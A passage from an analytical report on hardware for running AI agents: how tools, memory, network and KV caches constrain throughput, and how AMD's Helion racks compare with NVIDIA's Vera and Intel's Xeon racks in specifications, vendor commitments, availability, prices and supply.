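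*Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that ran apart from their model. Their tools ran on a cloud machine with 24 virtual CPUs from an older AMD EPYC processor, and they reached the model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, over the internet. Local tools took 62% of the time for questions about documents, 39% for coding and only 10.5% for web search. The web search agents spent about half their time waiting for replies from online services. They were slow but needed hardly any CPU time, so a rack full of CPU cores would not have made them much faster.

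Choi and colleagues limited how many CPU-heavy tools ran at once and assigned cores by task type, so that cores went to the agents that could use them. This made the CPU-heavy tasks up to 5.4 times as fast and cut the average time across a mix of tasks by up to 32%.

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of agents, measuring ten applications. In five of them, work outside the language model took nearly as much time as the model, or more. An agent that operates a desktop spent over 70% of its time on the desktop, and a machine learning research agent spent 90% running experiments. But those experiments used containers with GPUs, so a CPU-only rack could not have run them.

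The balance can also change from one request to the next. When Chang and colleagues tested Claude Code, the model took up to 90% of the time on some requests, such as database questions, and tools took up to 84% on others, such as map questions. A fixed ratio of CPUs to GPUs can't suit both, and even an operator with separate CPU racks can't change the ratio from hour to hour.

Measurements of one agent at a time may also exaggerate the CPU's share. A GPU is more efficient when it works on several requests together, but each request then takes longer. In another of Chang and colleagues' tests, the time per token rose from 7 milliseconds to 30 when the server handled four requests together instead of one. For the same agent, the model then replaced the desktop as the slowest part.

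### How much memory does each sandbox need?

The throughput model also leaves out main memory. *AgentCgroup* identified memory as the main bottleneck for coding agents on a machine with 24 cores and 128 gigabytes. Choi and colleagues point out that the paper extrapolated its numbers for 32 to 64 agents from single tasks.

*Beyond Energy* (2026) describes a small system similar to the separated one AMD proposes. Ten agents ran at a time on cloud machines and reached the model through a proxy server. Based on earlier observations, the researchers gave each agent 1.5 threads (logical cores) and 12 gigabytes of memory. If threads were the only limit, a full Helion rack could hold about 43,700 such agents. But the 131 terabytes of memory estimated earlier for a rack with 64-gigabyte modules would be enough for only about 10,900. Even with 128-gigabyte modules, half the threads would be left without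 an agent.

A fixed allocation of 12 gigabytes is more memory than most of a task needs. Chang and colleagues found that the median sandbox peaked at about 0.8 gigabytes, but one reached 28 while compiling and testing a program. Reserving enough memory for the worst case wastes most of it, but reserving too little risks failed builds.

Moving idle sandboxes out of memory may help. Chang and colleagues did this whenever a coding agent had waited longer than a set time for the model. Average memory use fell by more than three quarters, and the tasks took at most 0.5% longer. If this works as well across a rack, the limit would shift from memory back toward the cores.

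### Does the network slow agents down?

Putting ordinary coding agents in a separate rack from the GPUs adds very little delay. A prompt of 100,000 tokens is about 400 kilobytes of text, which takes 0.3 milliseconds to send at 10 gigabits per second. An agent that builds up to this length over 50 steps, and resends the whole prompt so far at each step, transmits about 10 megabytes in total, which takes 8 milliseconds. If every exchange between the racks adds a further millisecond, the total network delay is about 0.06 seconds, compared with the 25 seconds that the average Terminal-Bench task spent on the CPU side.

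The total traffic is also modest. If a Helios rack completed 144 such tasks per second, the agents would send it about 11.5 gigabits of text per second. One 100-gigabit connection could carry the traffic for eight Helios racks.

Some tools send much more data. The desktop agent that Chang and colleagues tested has to send a screenshot at each step, and their research agent moved over 20 megabytes of embeddings per request. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, which lets a database find passages on similar subjects. Converting such data for transmission and back again also uses CPU time on both sides.

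The strongest evidence for the analysts' warning comes from a system that answers questions about documents. Chang and colleagues put its language model, embedding model and database on three separate servers. When the system handled ten requests at a time, network transfers took 67.5% of total time. Moving the database and embedding model onto one server made the system 2.8 times as fast under light load and 4.5 times as fast under heavy load.

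Removing the transfers alone could give only about a threefold speedup, so the rest of the gain under heavy load probably came from shorter queues. The language model could stay on its own server, so the result gives little reason to avoid separating agents from it. The result does suggest keeping tools that exchange a lot of data together. An operator could run the database and a small embedding model on the same CPU node, or put a GPU next to the database if the embedding model needs one.

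KV caches are the other large item. The cache for a 100,000-token prompt, estimated earlier at 9.8 gigabytes, is about 25,000 times as large as the prompt's text. Sending it takes 0.8 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, or 0.1 seconds at 800. That may be acceptable occasionally, but not at every tool call. If 144 tasks per second each made 50 calls, and the average cache was half that size, moving every cache would take more than 280 terabits per second in each direction, almost three times the 102.4 terabits per second that AMD lists for Helion. The caches should therefore normally stay in the GPU rack.

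### Why GPU memory stays occupied

Moving the tools to another rack doesn't free the GPU memory that holds an agent's KV cache, because the model still needs the cache when the tool finishes.

This adds a third limit to the throughput model. Suppose each task takes 100 core-seconds and runs on one core, so its tools take 100 seconds in total. At 144 tasks per second, 14,400 agents would be waiting for tools at once. With 50,000 tokens each, their caches would fill about 71 terabytes, more than twice the GPU memory in a Helios rack. The host CPUs' main memory, at a terabyte per tray, would add at most 18 terabytes, which is still not enough.

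If all the caches stayed in GPU memory, the rack would have room for about 6,000 agents and could complete no more than 60 tasks per second. Buying 9,792 extra cores would then raise throughput from 46 tasks per second to 60, rather than 144. To reach 144, the server would have to store caches on drives or repeat the prefill, which increases *g*.

Faster tools help. If a build uses four cores to finish in 25 seconds instead of 100, a quarter as many caches sit idle. Chang and colleagues tested ten jobs that run a lot of code, giving each sandbox from 8 to 96 cores, and in the examples they show, the tools ran faster with more cores. Most agents gain much less from extra cores. In the Brown University experiments, going from one core to four shortened the average task by only about a second.

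Many of the longest waits have nothing to do with CPUs. Chang and colleagues examined one day of production records from a coding agent, covering 35,037 sessions. The median session was active for only 20% of its lifetime, and most pauses lasted between 1 and 10 minutes, often because the agent was waiting for a person. The service kept caches for five minutes, and 59.4% of sessions lost theirs at least once. Rebuilding them accounted for 31.5% of the estimated token cost. An operator could probably save more by managing these caches better than by speeding up the tools slightly.

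### Separate racks or more host CPUs?

Separate racks make the most sense for agents that run a lot of code and exchange little data with the model, such as coding agents that compile large programs. The tests with 128 web tasks also support separate racks, since even 64 to 72 cores per GPU were not enough. Summarizing a web page needs no GPU and produces a short text, so it can run anywhere.

Bursty demand is another reason to share cores. *Ready Cohorts* (2026) summarizes a study by Yang and colleagues, who found such bursts in production systems and built a prototype, Agora, that pools CPUs. As a rough example, suppose each of the 18 trays in a Helios rack serves 20 agents, and each agent needs 16 cores a tenth of the time. On average, two agents per tray need their cores at once, but the operator needs enough cores for about six to be nearly certain of meeting demand. That is 96 cores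 per tray, or 1,728 in total. If all 360 agents share one pool, enough cores for 53 agents at once gives about the same certainty and takes 848 cores.

The saving is smaller if many agents start their builds together, such as at the start of the working day. Sharing can also slow agents down. Chang and colleagues ran the same installation job in eight sandboxes, and it took 54 seconds when each had 16 CPUs of its own but 66 seconds when all eight shared 128 CPUs. An operator could create a pool without separate racks by using scheduling software to spread the sandboxes over the host CPUs of all the trays, but the sandboxes would then compete with the software that feeds the GPUs.

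More or faster host CPUs are the better choice when the inference software they run is the bottleneck. This software splits prompts into tokens, among other jobs. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* cites a measurement in which this step took up to 49% of the time before the model's first token, even though most of the prompt was already in the cache. The step typically runs on the GPU server, so adding a Helion rack beside it would make little difference. Host CPUs with more main memory could also hold more KV caches, whereas a separate rack could hold them only if they were sent over the network.

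Tools that exchange a lot of data with a GPU also work better on the GPU server, or at least in the same rack. These include large document searches if the embedding model runs on a GPU. The all-in-one Helion rack might suit these tools because its CPU and GPU nodes are close together, but the nodes are still separate servers connected by a network.

Neither choice helps if the GPUs are idle because too few requests are coming in. *ROSE* (2026) replayed a day of production traffic on eight NVIDIA H800 GPUs and found that they used an average of only 18.9% of their computing capacity. Operators buy enough GPUs for the busiest hours, so many are underused at other times. Before ordering CPU racks, an operator should check whether tool calls are waiting for cores while the GPUs are idle.

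## How does Helion compare with what Intel and Nvidia offer?

Intel and NVIDIA also offer racks built around their own processors for operators who need more CPU cores for agents. Both promoted them at the October 2026 OCP summit, where AMD announced Helion. Intel's densest rack has about 40% more cores than the CPU-only Helion rack, and NVIDIA's has about 30% fewer. The rack with the most cores may not serve the most agents, because the cores vary a lot in speed, threads and memory.

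### What Intel and NVIDIA announced at the summit

NVIDIA gave OCP the designs of its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack and the compute trays inside it, according to *Nvidia opens Vera Rubin architecture to help scale AI factories* (Gibson, 2026). The rack has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, so it competes with Helios more than with Helion. The designs are part of MGX, NVIDIA's family of modular servers and racks. A new version, MGX 1.2, supports racks of up to 250 kilowatts and has a liquid-cooled power bar that can carry 5,000 amperes, which would supply 250 kilowatts at 50 volts.

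NVIDIA also presented a design specification for a rack that holds only its Vera CPUs. Like the CPU-only Helion rack, it is meant to run agents' tools and sandboxes.

IT之家's *OCP峰会：英伟达开放Vera Rubin架构助力全球AI工厂* (2026) reports that NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Meta published version 0.7 of an Open Data Center Specification for power, cooling and physical layout. AMD and NVIDIA are therefore cooperating on data center design while competing to supply the hardware. Meta will use NVIDIA's Spectrum-6 Ethernet switch, which has a capacity of 102.4 terabits per second. AMD lists the same number for Helion's network, which makes it a little more likely that AMD's figure describes a single switch.

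Intel announced racks of Xeon CPUs with more than 46,000 cores, which compete with the CPU-only Helion rack. It also gave new details of the GPU D-series, a PCIe card for inference that competes with the MI350P cards in the all-in-one rack.

Intel and NVIDIA had already announced the processors in these racks. NVIDIA (2026) introduced the Vera CPU rack on 16 March, and Intel (2026) launched its Xeon 6+ processors on 1 June.

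### NVIDIA's Vera CPU rack

NVIDIA says its rack has 256 Vera processors with 88 cores each, for a total of 22,528 cores. Each core runs two threads, so the rack can run 45,056 at once. It is 48U high, about the same as Helion's 44 OU, and requires liquid cooling.

A rack can hold up to 400 terabytes of LPDDR5X memory, but NVIDIA recommends 200, which is nearly 9 gigabytes per core. It has 64 slots for BlueField-4 cards, one for every four CPUs. These are network cards with their own processors, which take over some of the networking, storage and security work from the CPUs. NVIDIA describes the whole specification as preliminary and still lists the slots' PCIe generation as "Xx".

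NVIDIA does not appear to have published the rack's total power draw. An operator can set each processor to between 250 and 450 watts, so the 256 processors alone draw between 64 and 115 kilowatts. At the highest setting, they need 50% more power than the 128 EPYC 9996 processors in a Helion rack.

NVIDIA planned to release the rack in the second half of 2026, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reports in *Nvidia begins shipping Vera CPU for AI data centres* that NVIDIA had begun delivering the processor by early September. NVIDIA says its vice president Ian Buck personally delivered the first Vera systems to Anthropic, OpenAI, Oracle and SpaceXAI. It is unclear whether any customer has received a full rack of 256 processors.

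Vera's cores use Armv9.2-A, a version of the Arm instruction set (TechSpot (2026)), whereas AMD's and Intel's use x86. Python scripts and most common open-source tools run on both. A program compiled only for x86 needs translation software to run on Arm, which slows it down. An agent that tries to install a package with no Arm version may have to compile it first, which takes CPU time and can fail. A company whose servers use x86 will usually want its coding agents to test on x86 too.

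Intel argues that companies kept buying x86 servers over earlier rivals such as PowerPC and Alpha because software compatibility mattered more to them than benchmark results. Intel has a commercial interest in this argument. Compatibility probably matters less to an AI developer that builds its own sandboxes and can prepare Arm versions of the software once for all of them.

### Intel's Xeon racks

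At the Computex trade show in June, Intel said it was developing rack reference designs with Foxconn and other manufacturers. *Intel and pals cram 36,864 CPU cores into a 100kW rack* (Mann, 2026) describes racks with up to 128 Xeon processors, up to 384 terabytes of DDR5 memory and a power draw of about 100 kilowatts. Intel's plan is the closest match to Helion because it is also meant for manufacturers to adapt and has the same number of processors.

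Buyers can choose the rack with either 16,384 performance cores or 36,864 efficient cores. Efficient cores are smaller and slower, and each runs one thread. Intel (2026) recommends performance cores for coordinating agents and running small models on the CPU, and efficient cores for packing in as many agents as possible. Both kinds can run sandboxes.

The efficient-core version is liquid-cooled and fits its 128 processors into 32U, according to Futurum's *Intel’s COMPUTEX Keynote Reframes an Iconic Company as a Silicon-to-Systems AI Lab* (2026). That is four processors per U, about as dense as the Helion layout estimated earlier.

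The racks Intel showed in October are larger. Some configurations have more than 46,000 cores and draw 133.45 kilowatts. Intel's release doesn't include how many processors they use, but 160 of the 288-core Xeon 6+ processors would provide 46,080 cores. Martin, who covered the summit for CRN, names Asus, Gigabyte and Supermicro among the manufacturers. Intel does not appear to have said when customers can get the June or October designs.

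### The racks side by side

The table leaves out Intel's performance-core rack. "Unpublished" marks figures the companies do not appear to have released. The processor count for Intel's October rack and the figures per core and per kilowatt are calculations. Helion's power rating is the one EconoTimes reported.

| | Helion, CPU-only | NVIDIA Vera CPU rack | Intel Xeon 6+, June design | Intel Xeon 6+, October rack |
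|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 128 | 256 | 128 | about 160 |
| Cores | 32,768 | 22,528 | 36,864 | over 46,000 |
| Threads | 65,536 | 45,056 | 36,864 | over 46,000 |
| Instruction set | x86 | Arm | x86 | x86 |
| Memory | unpublished | up to 400 TB, 200 TB recommended | up to 384 TB | unpublished |
| Memory bandwidth per core | 4.0 or 6.4 GB/s | 13.6 GB/s | 2.7 GB/s | 2.7 GB/s |
| Network | unpublished for this version | 64 slots for BlueField-4 cards, Spectrum-X Ethernet | unpublished | unpublished |
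| Cooling | liquid, or air with less power | liquid | liquid | unpublished |
| Power | about 120 kW | unpublished | about 100 kW | 133.45 kW |
| Cores per kilowatt | 273 | unknown | 369 | about 345 |
| Availability | first racks planned for November 2026 | planned for second half of 2026 | unpublished | unpublished |

Intel has the most cores per kilowatt. With 100 kilowatts, an operator could run about 36,900 cores in Intel's June design, compared with 27,300 in a Helion rack at the reported power. Helion supports more threads on the same power, about 54,600 to Intel's 36,900. Helion's power figure is the least certain in the table, and a manufacturer that chose the 400-watt EPYC 9956 would probably get closer to Intel's cores per kilowatt.

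### Why core counts don't rank the racks

A rack with fewer cores can still do more work if each core is fast enough. NVIDIA's rack matches Helion's total if a Vera core does about 45% more work than an EPYC 9996 core. Intel's October rack matches it if an efficient Xeon core does about 71% as much work as the EPYC core. More cores aren't always better within Intel's own range either, since the company recommends its 16,384-core design for some tasks and its 36,864-core design for others.

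Even if two racks complete the same number of tests per hour, each agent spends less time waiting for its test results on the rack with faster cores, so its KV cache sits idle for less time.

AMD's 65,536 threads and Intel's 46,000 are no more comparable than the core counts. Two threads on one core share its circuits, so the second adds much less than a second core would. If the second thread added 25%, for example, Helion's 32,768 cores would do as much as 40,960 similar cores with one thread each. The gain is larger when programs often wait for memory and close to zero when they don't.

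Memory bandwidth per core varies by a factor of five. Vera's 88 cores share up to 1.2 terabytes per second. The 288 cores of a Xeon 6+ share up to 768 gigabytes per second, from 12 memory channels that each make up to 8 billion transfers a second. If every core read a gigabyte from memory at the same time, the reads would take at least 0.07 seconds on Vera, 0.16 on a 9996 with MRDIMMs, 0.25 on a 9996 with ordinary modules and 0.37 on the Xeon.

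An agent that analyzes large tables or searches an index in memory would benefit from Vera's bandwidth. One that edits a few source files works mostly from the processor's cache, where AMD has the advantage. The 9996 has 4 megabytes of level 3 cache per core, compared with less than 2 on Vera.

The companies' agent counts add little to this comparison. NVIDIA says its rack supports more than 22,500 environments at once, which is one per core, and AMD seems to use the same ratio.

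### What the companies claim about speed

In *Count the Work Done. Not Just the Cores*, Eibschitz Segal argues that buyers should measure how much agent work a system completes within their limits on delay, cost and power. She makes this case for Intel, but Intel's October release gives the number of cores per rack and no measurement of completed agent work.

NVIDIA does give a speed figure for Vera, which it says is up to 1.8 times as fast as leading x86 processors at compiling generated code, running Python tools and analyzing software. According to a footnote, the figure comes from measured data and the comparison is with a "latest generation x86 CPU". NVIDIA doesn't name that processor, so it could be a Xeon, one of AMD's older Turin processors or Venice, which AMD launched only in July. If every Vera core were 1.8 times as fast as a Helion core, the NVIDIA rack would do about 24% more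 work than Helion. But 1.8 is the best case, and the x86 cores in the test were probably not those of the 9996.

Dotson (2026), in *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs*, also reports a 1.8-fold improvement on Terminal-Bench, apparently over Grace, NVIDIA's previous CPU. That is a large gain for this benchmark, since more than doubling the clock speed in the Brown University experiments made the average task only about 1.2 times as fast. NVIDIA may have reached the higher figure by counting only the CPU's work or by running many tasks at once.

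AMD claims nearly the opposite result. In the 100-kilowatt model that gives Venice a 3.3-fold lead over Vera, AMD estimates that even its older EPYC 9965 does 2.37 times as much work as Vera and roughly 1.6 times as much as Intel's Xeon 6980P. The 6980P has 128 performance cores, and the comparison doesn't cover the 288-core Xeon 6+ in Intel's densest racks.

NVIDIA emphasizes how quickly a task finishes, while AMD emphasizes how much a rack completes for a given amount of power, so both could be right by their own measure. Part of the gap also comes from AMD's assumption that Vera is 1.63 times as fast as Grace, whereas NVIDIA says it is about twice as fast on several benchmarks. If Vera is twice as fast, AMD's projected lead would fall from 3.3 times to about 2.7 times. That is still large, but it depends on AMD's assumptions about how many servers fit within the power limit. Futurum's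 *Can AMD EPYC Extend Its Lead Over Vera and Xeon* notes that NVIDIA prefers to count tokens per megawatt, which includes the GPUs' work and would therefore be higher with a fast CPU that keeps them busy.

Standard benchmarks don't yet allow a direct comparison either. NVIDIA disclosed SPEC CPU 2026 results for Vera in July, according to *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* (Roach, 2026). AMD estimated a score of 4,900 for two 9996 processors, but on the 2017 version, which uses a different set of programs. A buyer could learn more by replaying a few hundred of its own agent tasks on one server of each kind, with all the cores busy, and recording the throughput, the slowest tasks and the power use.

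### Intel's alternative to the all-in-one rack

Each card in Intel's GPU D-series has up to 480 gigabytes of LPDDR5X memory, more than three times as much as AMD's MI350P, but reads it at only 1.5 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the MI350P. The Intel card draws 350 watts and can run in ordinary air-cooled servers. Its peak speed with eight-bit numbers is 1.3 petaflops, compared with 2.3 for the MI350P at 600 watts, so the two cards have almost the same peak speed per watt.

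The large memory would let a company keep many more conversations on each card. After loading the eight-bit version of Qwen3.5-122B, a D-series card has 358 gigabytes left, enough for 36 contexts of 100,000 tokens at the size assumed earlier, compared with two on an MI350P.

But the card couldn't serve 36 agents quickly if they were all generating text at once. For each new token, it would have to read most of its memory, which takes about 0.3 seconds, so each agent would get three or four tokens per second. An MI350P can read all of its memory in less than 0.04 seconds. The D-series therefore suits agents that spend most of their time waiting for tools or people, because their caches can stay on the card while only a few agents need its bandwidth at any moment.

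Intel says one card supports models with up to 300 billion parameters, and eight support more than a trillion. Martin reports that a server can hold up to eight cards and that customers are testing samples. Martin compares the D-series with NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, which has 2 petaflops of eight-bit compute but only 96 gigabytes of memory. Intel sells the D-series as a card for existing servers. Unlike AMD with Helion, Intel does not appear to have announced a rack design, which in its case would combine the D-series with Xeon nodes and a token router.

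### Who can build each rack?

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA all let outside manufacturers build their CPU racks, and each company's design requires its own processors: EPYC for Helion, Xeon for Intel's racks and Vera for NVIDIA's.

Supermicro and Gigabyte build dense racks for both EPYC and Xeon, so a customer could compare the two without changing manufacturer. Switching between EPYC and Xeon later is also fairly easy because both use x86. A customer who switches from NVIDIA's rack to either would need x86 versions of any compiled software.

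NVIDIA has contributed the most to OCP so far. It promised the Vera Rubin rack and tray designs in 2025 and contributed them in 2026. AMD plans to contribute the Helion specification but does not appear to have done so yet. Intel says that many of its partners' racks follow Open Rack version 3, an existing OCP standard, but doesn't mention contributing the rack designs themselves in its announcement. Gibson describes the specification for NVIDIA's CPU rack as an extension of MGX but doesn't say whether it was part of NVIDIA's contribution.

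Killian points out in HotHardware that NVIDIA's NVL72 racks also draw on OCP standards, since MGX is part of OCP. *Case Study* (Norton, 2025), a presentation by an NVIDIA engineer, describes the MGX rack and tray specification as an OCP contribution built on OCP specifications. AMD's use of Open Rack therefore distinguishes Helion from NVIDIA's racks less than the phrase "open blueprint" might suggest.

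The Helion and MGX racks both draw on OCP specifications, but that doesn't make them interchangeable. Helion's trays are for a 21-inch rack, while Norton lists support for 19-inch equipment among the MGX rack's features, and MGX 1.2 makes that support native. An operator who wants to put Helion trays in an MGX rack would need to check that the width, cooling connectors and power bar all match.

NVIDIA also benefits commercially from giving away its designs. 张, in *英伟达开放Vera Rubin机架设计，AI数据中心标准之争提前打响*, interprets the contribution as an attempt to make NVIDIA's technology the standard for the whole data center. The research firm IDC expects spending on OCP-standard equipment to reach about $800 billion in 2029, so whoever sets those standards could gain a great deal. NVIDIA (2026) says more than 200 partners already use MGX designs. A parts maker that has invested in MGX connectors and cooling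 has a reason to keep making them, which lowers the cost of NVIDIA's next rack.

AMD presumably hopes Helion will have the same effect, but Helion relies more on formats that others developed. This may make it easier to adopt for a company whose existing Open Rack cabinets can supply enough power. The Vera CPU rack has a similar advantage for a company that already runs NVL72 racks, because it uses the same MGX power, cooling and service equipment.

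## Who is building Helion racks, and when can they be bought?

Eight companies have said they support Helion, and at least two of them, Supermicro and HPE, plan to sell a rack based on it. As of early December 2026, no manufacturer appears to have published a price or delivery date, and AMD does not appear to have named a customer.

### Did the racks arrive in November?

Gibson reported that AMD, in its 12 October announcement, said its partners were still developing their configurations and planned to make them available in November 2026. *AMD, AI 에이전트용 서버 랙 공개…CPU·GPU 필요에 따라 조합* (박, 2026) also gave November as the release date. But Tom's Hardware reported in its headline that day that the design "ships next year".

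Both dates could be right, since a manufacturer may call a rack available once it accepts orders, and the buyer may then wait months for delivery. Alternatively, Tom's Hardware may have confused the rack's date with that of the Verano processor, which AMD showed at the same summit and which is due in 2027.

On 12 November, EconoTimes reported that the Helion range had more than 10 certified rack models, but it did not name the models, their manufacturers or the certifier. OCP is unlikely to have certified them, because AMD does not seem to have contributed the Helion specification to it yet. AMD probably certified them itself, which would normally mean that it had tested a particular combination of servers, switches, power and cooling.

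The ten certified models may come from fewer than ten manufacturers. For example, five companies could account for all ten if each offered a liquid-cooled and an air-cooled version of one rack. A company may also have a certified model before it starts taking orders. AMD does not appear to have published a list of the certified models, so a buyer would have to ask each manufacturer.

### What the eight companies promised

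According to 龙's *AMD推出Helion智能体AI机架设计，最高支持32768核，思科戴尔等八厂商联合背书*, the eight companies are Cisco, Dell, Hon Hai, HPE, Lenovo, QCT, Supermicro and Wiwynn. Hon Hai is Foxconn's parent company. QCT and Wiwynn are Taiwanese companies that build servers for large data centers. All eight issued statements with AMD's announcement, but some made much firmer commitments than others.

| Company | What it has said or agreed to | Commitment |
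|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Will bring Helion to market through its own range of data center systems | Planned product |
| HPE | Is working with AMD on a Helion rack that carries HPE's name | Planned product |
| Dell | Offers Helion in combination with its PowerRack infrastructure | Plan, without a named model |
| Lenovo, Hon Hai | Plan to support Helion | General plan |
| Cisco | Helion and Cisco's infrastructure together give customers more flexibility | Statement of support |
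| QCT, Wiwynn | Support Helion | Statement of support |

Supermicro made the clearest promise in October, when its chief business officer, Vik Malyala, said the company would sell Helion through its Data Center Building Block Solutions, which combine servers, cooling, power and other equipment into complete systems. Supermicro already builds dense racks with Venice processors, so it may need to change relatively little.

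Arun Narayanan, who runs Dell's compute and networking business, described Helion with PowerRack, Dell's line of ready-assembled racks, as a complete and validated way to deploy computing for agents. "Validated" suggests that Dell has tested the combination or intends to, but the quoted statement includes no model name or date.

Cisco may supply the network and management software rather than the rack itself. Jeremy Foster, who runs its computing business, said agents change what customers need in connections, management and security as well as computing power. Cisco was already working with AMD on such software before Helion. Fierce Network reported in July that Cisco Cloud Control would manage AMD machines that run AI locally, alongside models in data centers and the cloud. The software monitors each agent's token use and can quarantine an agent that uses too many. An operator with thousands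 of agents in one rack would need something similar, but Cisco does not appear to have announced a version for Helion.

None of these commitments is exclusive. Foxconn is also developing racks with Intel, Supermicro builds racks for Intel's processors, and Dell sells racks based on NVIDIA's designs. A manufacturer that supports several chip makers can wait to see which racks customers order before building many of any one kind.

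### HPE's rack

The most recent news of a specific product came on 2 December, when HPE and AMD announced a wider partnership that includes the "AMD Helion Agentic AI Rack from HPE". The rack will use Venice processors and offer enterprises and hyperscalers a choice of CPU and GPU configurations, according to *AMD, HP partner on AI deployment, enterprise modernisation* (Gibson, 2026). HPE therefore seems to be planning both CPU-only and mixed versions.

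It is less clear whether HPE already sells the rack. LeMagIT's *Serveurs : HPE mise sur AMD pour contrer Dell associé à Nvidia* (2026) describes HPE as assembling and selling both Helios and Helion. But Gibson describes AMD and HPE as still "collaborating on" the Helion rack, and 财联社's *惠与与AMD扩大AI基础设施合作 将推出智能体AI机架并部署Helios系统* (2026) reports that the companies will develop it together. If the rack was still in development in December, it missed the November date, at least for HPE.

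By contrast, HPE (2026) calls its other AMD rack, Helios, available in the announcement. Hsiao (2026) reported the first revenue shipments of Helios in early November, in *AMD expands server CPU ambitions*. LeMagIT may have combined the two racks in one description, although only Helios was ready.

The table compares how far each design had come by early December.

| Stage | Helion | Helios |
|---|---|---|
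| Announced | 12 October 2026 | 2025 |
| Certified | More than 10 models, according to EconoTimes | Not reported |
| Orderable | HPE sells it, according to LeMagIT, but AMD and HPE describe joint development | HPE calls its rack available |
| Shipped | No public report | First revenue shipments by early November 2026 |

Helios took about a year to get from its first public display to revenue. Helion should take less time because it combines fairly ordinary CPU servers and PCIe cards in an existing rack format, whereas Helios needed new GPUs and a new double-width rack. Still, the end of November was only seven weeks after the announcement, so manufacturers could have met that date only if they had started well before October.

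### Customers and prices

AMD named no customer or deployment in its October announcement, and there seems to be no public report of one since. By contrast, when AMD launched Helios in July, OpenAI had already run models on Helios racks for three months, according to Fierce Network, and had agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs. Meta had agreed to deploy the same amount, and Anthropic up to 2 gigawatts.

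HPE also has a Helios order, which Schilling, in *AMD*, puts at $1.2 billion. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*, gives the price of a rack as $5 million to $5.5 million, so the order would cover roughly 220 to 240 racks if it included nothing else.

Meta is a plausible early customer for the CPU-only rack. Santosh Janardhan, its head of infrastructure, said at the July launch that CPUs had become "at least as important, if not more" than GPUs, because the code that agents write has to run somewhere. EconoTimes reports that Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026. But Janardhan is handing his job to Dave Brown. Meta also designs much of its own equipment, so it could buy thousands of Venice processors for its agents without ordering a Helion rack. Other hyperscalers could do the same, so the lack of a named Helion customer is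 weak evidence about demand for the rack's processors.

AMD has not published a price for Helion either. It may never do so, because each manufacturer will choose its own parts and set its own price. The processors in a full CPU-only rack have a combined list price of $1.9 million, a little over a third of the reported price of a Helios rack.

Memory could cost as much as the processors. With the 131 terabytes estimated earlier for 64-gigabyte modules, every dollar per gigabyte adds $131,000 to the price. At about $14.50 per gigabyte, the two costs would be equal and would total $3.8 million before drives, networking, power equipment, cooling or assembly. With 128-gigabyte modules, memory would cost as much as the processors at $7.30 per gigabyte. These figures are calculated from an assumed amount of memory and are not quotes.

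Price per rack would also be a poor basis for comparison, because an air-cooled Helion rack may have about half as many processors as a liquid-cooled one. Buyers would do better to compare the cost per core with a given amount of memory, including installation and support.

### How much demand does AMD expect?

AMD forecasts that spending on server CPUs will reach $200 billion a year by 2030. At list price, that would buy about 13.4 million EPYC 9996 processors, enough to fill around 105,000 CPU-only racks. Most of the money won't go to racks like Helion, since the forecast also covers host CPUs and ordinary servers.

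AMD benefits if customers and investors believe this forecast, and the company's predictions have changed quickly. According to Fierce Network, AMD once predicted that the AI accelerator market would reach $500 billion by 2028, but a year later predicted $1.4 trillion by 2030. Fierce Network also warns about circular financing, in which suppliers invest in the companies that buy from them. AMD's agreement with Anthropic, for example, includes an AMD investment of up to $5 billion.

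If both of AMD's forecasts for 2030 come true, the accelerator market will be seven times as large as the server CPU market. Operators would then spend far more on accelerators than on CPUs, though Janardhan may still be right that CPUs matter as much as GPUs for running agents.

There is some evidence of demand. Lisa Su said in July that customers wanted Venice more than they had wanted any earlier EPYC generation at launch. On its earnings call in early November, AMD again emphasized demand for CPUs that run agents and support accelerators, Hsiao reports. The call covered the third quarter, which ended before AMD announced Helion, so that quarter's server sales may reflect demand for agent CPUs in general but cannot include finished Helion racks.

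### Are there enough processors?

Strong demand for AMD's Venice processors could delay Helion. AMD said in July that Venice was in full production and that every major server maker and cloud provider would begin introducing it in the fourth quarter. Helion racks need the same processors at the same time as those products. HPE alone announced four new ProLiant servers with Venice processors on the day it announced its Helion rack. The 128 processors in one full rack could instead go into 64 ordinary two-processor servers, which a manufacturer could sell to dozens of customers.

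Wallstreetcn reported on 29 September that CPU delivery times had lengthened to 25–30 weeks. In its headline, it attributed this to demand from Muse, Meta's AI service. The range applies to CPUs in general, so the wait for Venice could be shorter or longer.

Processors ordered on 5 December with a wait of 25 to 30 weeks would arrive between late May and early July 2027. The manufacturer would then have to assemble and test the rack. This timing would fit the 2027 date in Tom's Hardware. But large manufacturers often reserve processors long in advance, so the first racks could ship much sooner, while later customers wait.

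Instead of waiting for Helion, a company that wants a few thousand cores for agents could order ordinary servers with the same Venice processors and put them in its existing racks.

Another drawback of waiting is that the processors in a Helion rack delivered in mid-2027 might be AMD's newest main server generation for only a year or so. AMD plans the next generation, code-named Florence, for 2028.

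### Getting by with less memory

Memory is the other likely constraint, because it is expensive and a rack with thousands of agents needs so much of it. AMD proposes to address this with MEXT Predictive Memory, a program that lets a server use flash drives to extend its main memory. Gibson explains how it works in a December article.

1. MEXT finds pages of memory (small blocks of data) that programs have not used much recently.
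2. It moves them to a flash drive, which frees main memory for other programs.
3. It predicts which pages a program will need next.
4. It copies those pages back to main memory before the program asks for them.

Programs can use the flash as ordinary memory without being changed. This could suit agents well, because their sandboxes are often idle. If flash could hold half of each agent's memory, a rack with 131 terabytes would have room for about 21,800 agents at 12 gigabytes each, instead of 10,900.

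How well this works depends on how accurate MEXT's predictions are. A read from main memory takes roughly 0.1 microseconds, and a read from flash takes roughly 100. If a fraction *p* of the reads has to wait for flash, the average read takes about 0.1 + 100*p* microseconds. The average rises by only 1% if MEXT misses one read in 100,000, but it doubles if MEXT misses one in 1,000.

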